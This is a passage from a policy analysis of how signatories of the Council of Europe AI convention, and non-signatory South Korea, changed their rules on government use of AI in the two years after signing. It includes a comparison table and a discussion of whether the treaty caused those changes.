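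American officials had no firm reason under the convention to keep the notice requirement, because the United States has not ratified it and the text heavily qualifies the duty to inform people. Dropping the discrimination checks is harder to reconcile with the convention, which requires measures to ensure that AI respects equality, though an administration could still argue that existing civil rights law is enough.

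US federal agencies also publish yearly lists of the AI they use, and in December 2024 the lists contained more than 1,700 uses. Trump ordered them in 2020, and Congress made them a legal requirement in 2022. The lists give researchers and journalists a better starting point than most signatories offer, though they did not result from the treaty.

The Trump administration has shown no sign of seeking ratification. In September 2025, a White House official, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control and govern AI centrally. In January 2026, Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. But the AI convention was not on that list, and the Dutch Treaty Database still showed the American signature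 in October 2026. A later president could therefore seek ratification without signing again.

### South Korea, Canada and Japan

South Korea neither negotiated nor signed the convention, yet it passed a general AI law in December 2024. The law, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. It was meant to promote the industry and make AI more trustworthy. Its "high-impact" category includes systems that help public bodies decide who qualifies for a public service. Most duties fall on the organisations that develop or supply AI, which must manage risks, provide human oversight, keep records and tell users that a product relies on high-impact AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

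The Korean law shows that a country can regulate AI quickly without the treaty, but it is only a rough comparison for Switzerland. OFCOM noted in autumn 2024 that bills in Brazil, Canada and South Korea were well advanced, while the Swiss had not begun to draft one. South Korea also has a large technology industry to promote, and its law deals more with suppliers than with the public bodies that use their systems.

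Canada is the only one of those three countries that has signed the convention. Its bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had parliament suspended after announcing his resignation, and Canada signed the treaty a month later. Since 2020, however, a government directive has required federal agencies to assess the impact of new systems that make or support decisions about people, give notice, and explain the results. Canada could probably cite this directive if it ratified, just as Britain could cite its published records.

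Japan signed on the same day as Canada and passed an AI law in May 2025. The law mainly promotes AI research and use, and has no penalties. It is closer to the voluntary approach Japan already preferred than to new limits on government.

### Results after two years

The table shows the most relevant change in each place and whether the government gave the convention as its main reason.

| | Signed | Ratified | Change in civilian rules | Treaty named as the cause |
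|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | March 2025 | No | None yet; consultation on a bill in spring 2027 | Yes |
| European Union | September 2024 | May 2026 | High-risk duties postponed in July 2026 | No; late standards and supervision |
| Norway | September 2024 | No | Draft law published in June 2025 | No; the EU's AI Act |
| Britain | September 2024 | No | Automated decisions allowed more widely in 2025 | No; simpler data rules |
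| United States | September 2024 | No | Some safeguards for agencies removed in April 2025 | No; fewer barriers to AI |
| South Korea | No | No | AI Basic Act in force since January 2026 | No; industry and public trust |

Three of the five signatories in the table postponed or loosened some of their protections after signing, while the country that stayed out passed a new law. An election explains the American change, an older bill explains the British one, and late technical standards explain much of the European one. Comparing rules before and after signing is therefore not a reliable way to show that the treaty did harm, just as it would not be a reliable way to credit a treaty with reforms its members had already planned.

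Two years is also too short to rule out an effect. Britain passed its Data Protection Act, one of the best-documented results of Convention 108, three years after signing the treaty. An earlier bill had lapsed when the government called an election in 1983. Switzerland has moved more slowly on the AI convention so far, having announced a plan but not yet published a bill.

The Swiss bill will be a better test once its text is public. The most useful provisions to look for are a public register of government systems and notice of partly automated decisions, because OFCOM linked both to the treaty and expected no general AI rules without it. If the bill includes them and parliament keeps them, that will be fairly strong evidence that the convention changed how a government uses AI. If parliament removes them and Switzerland ratifies anyway, the treaty's general wording will have let the country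 join while changing much less.
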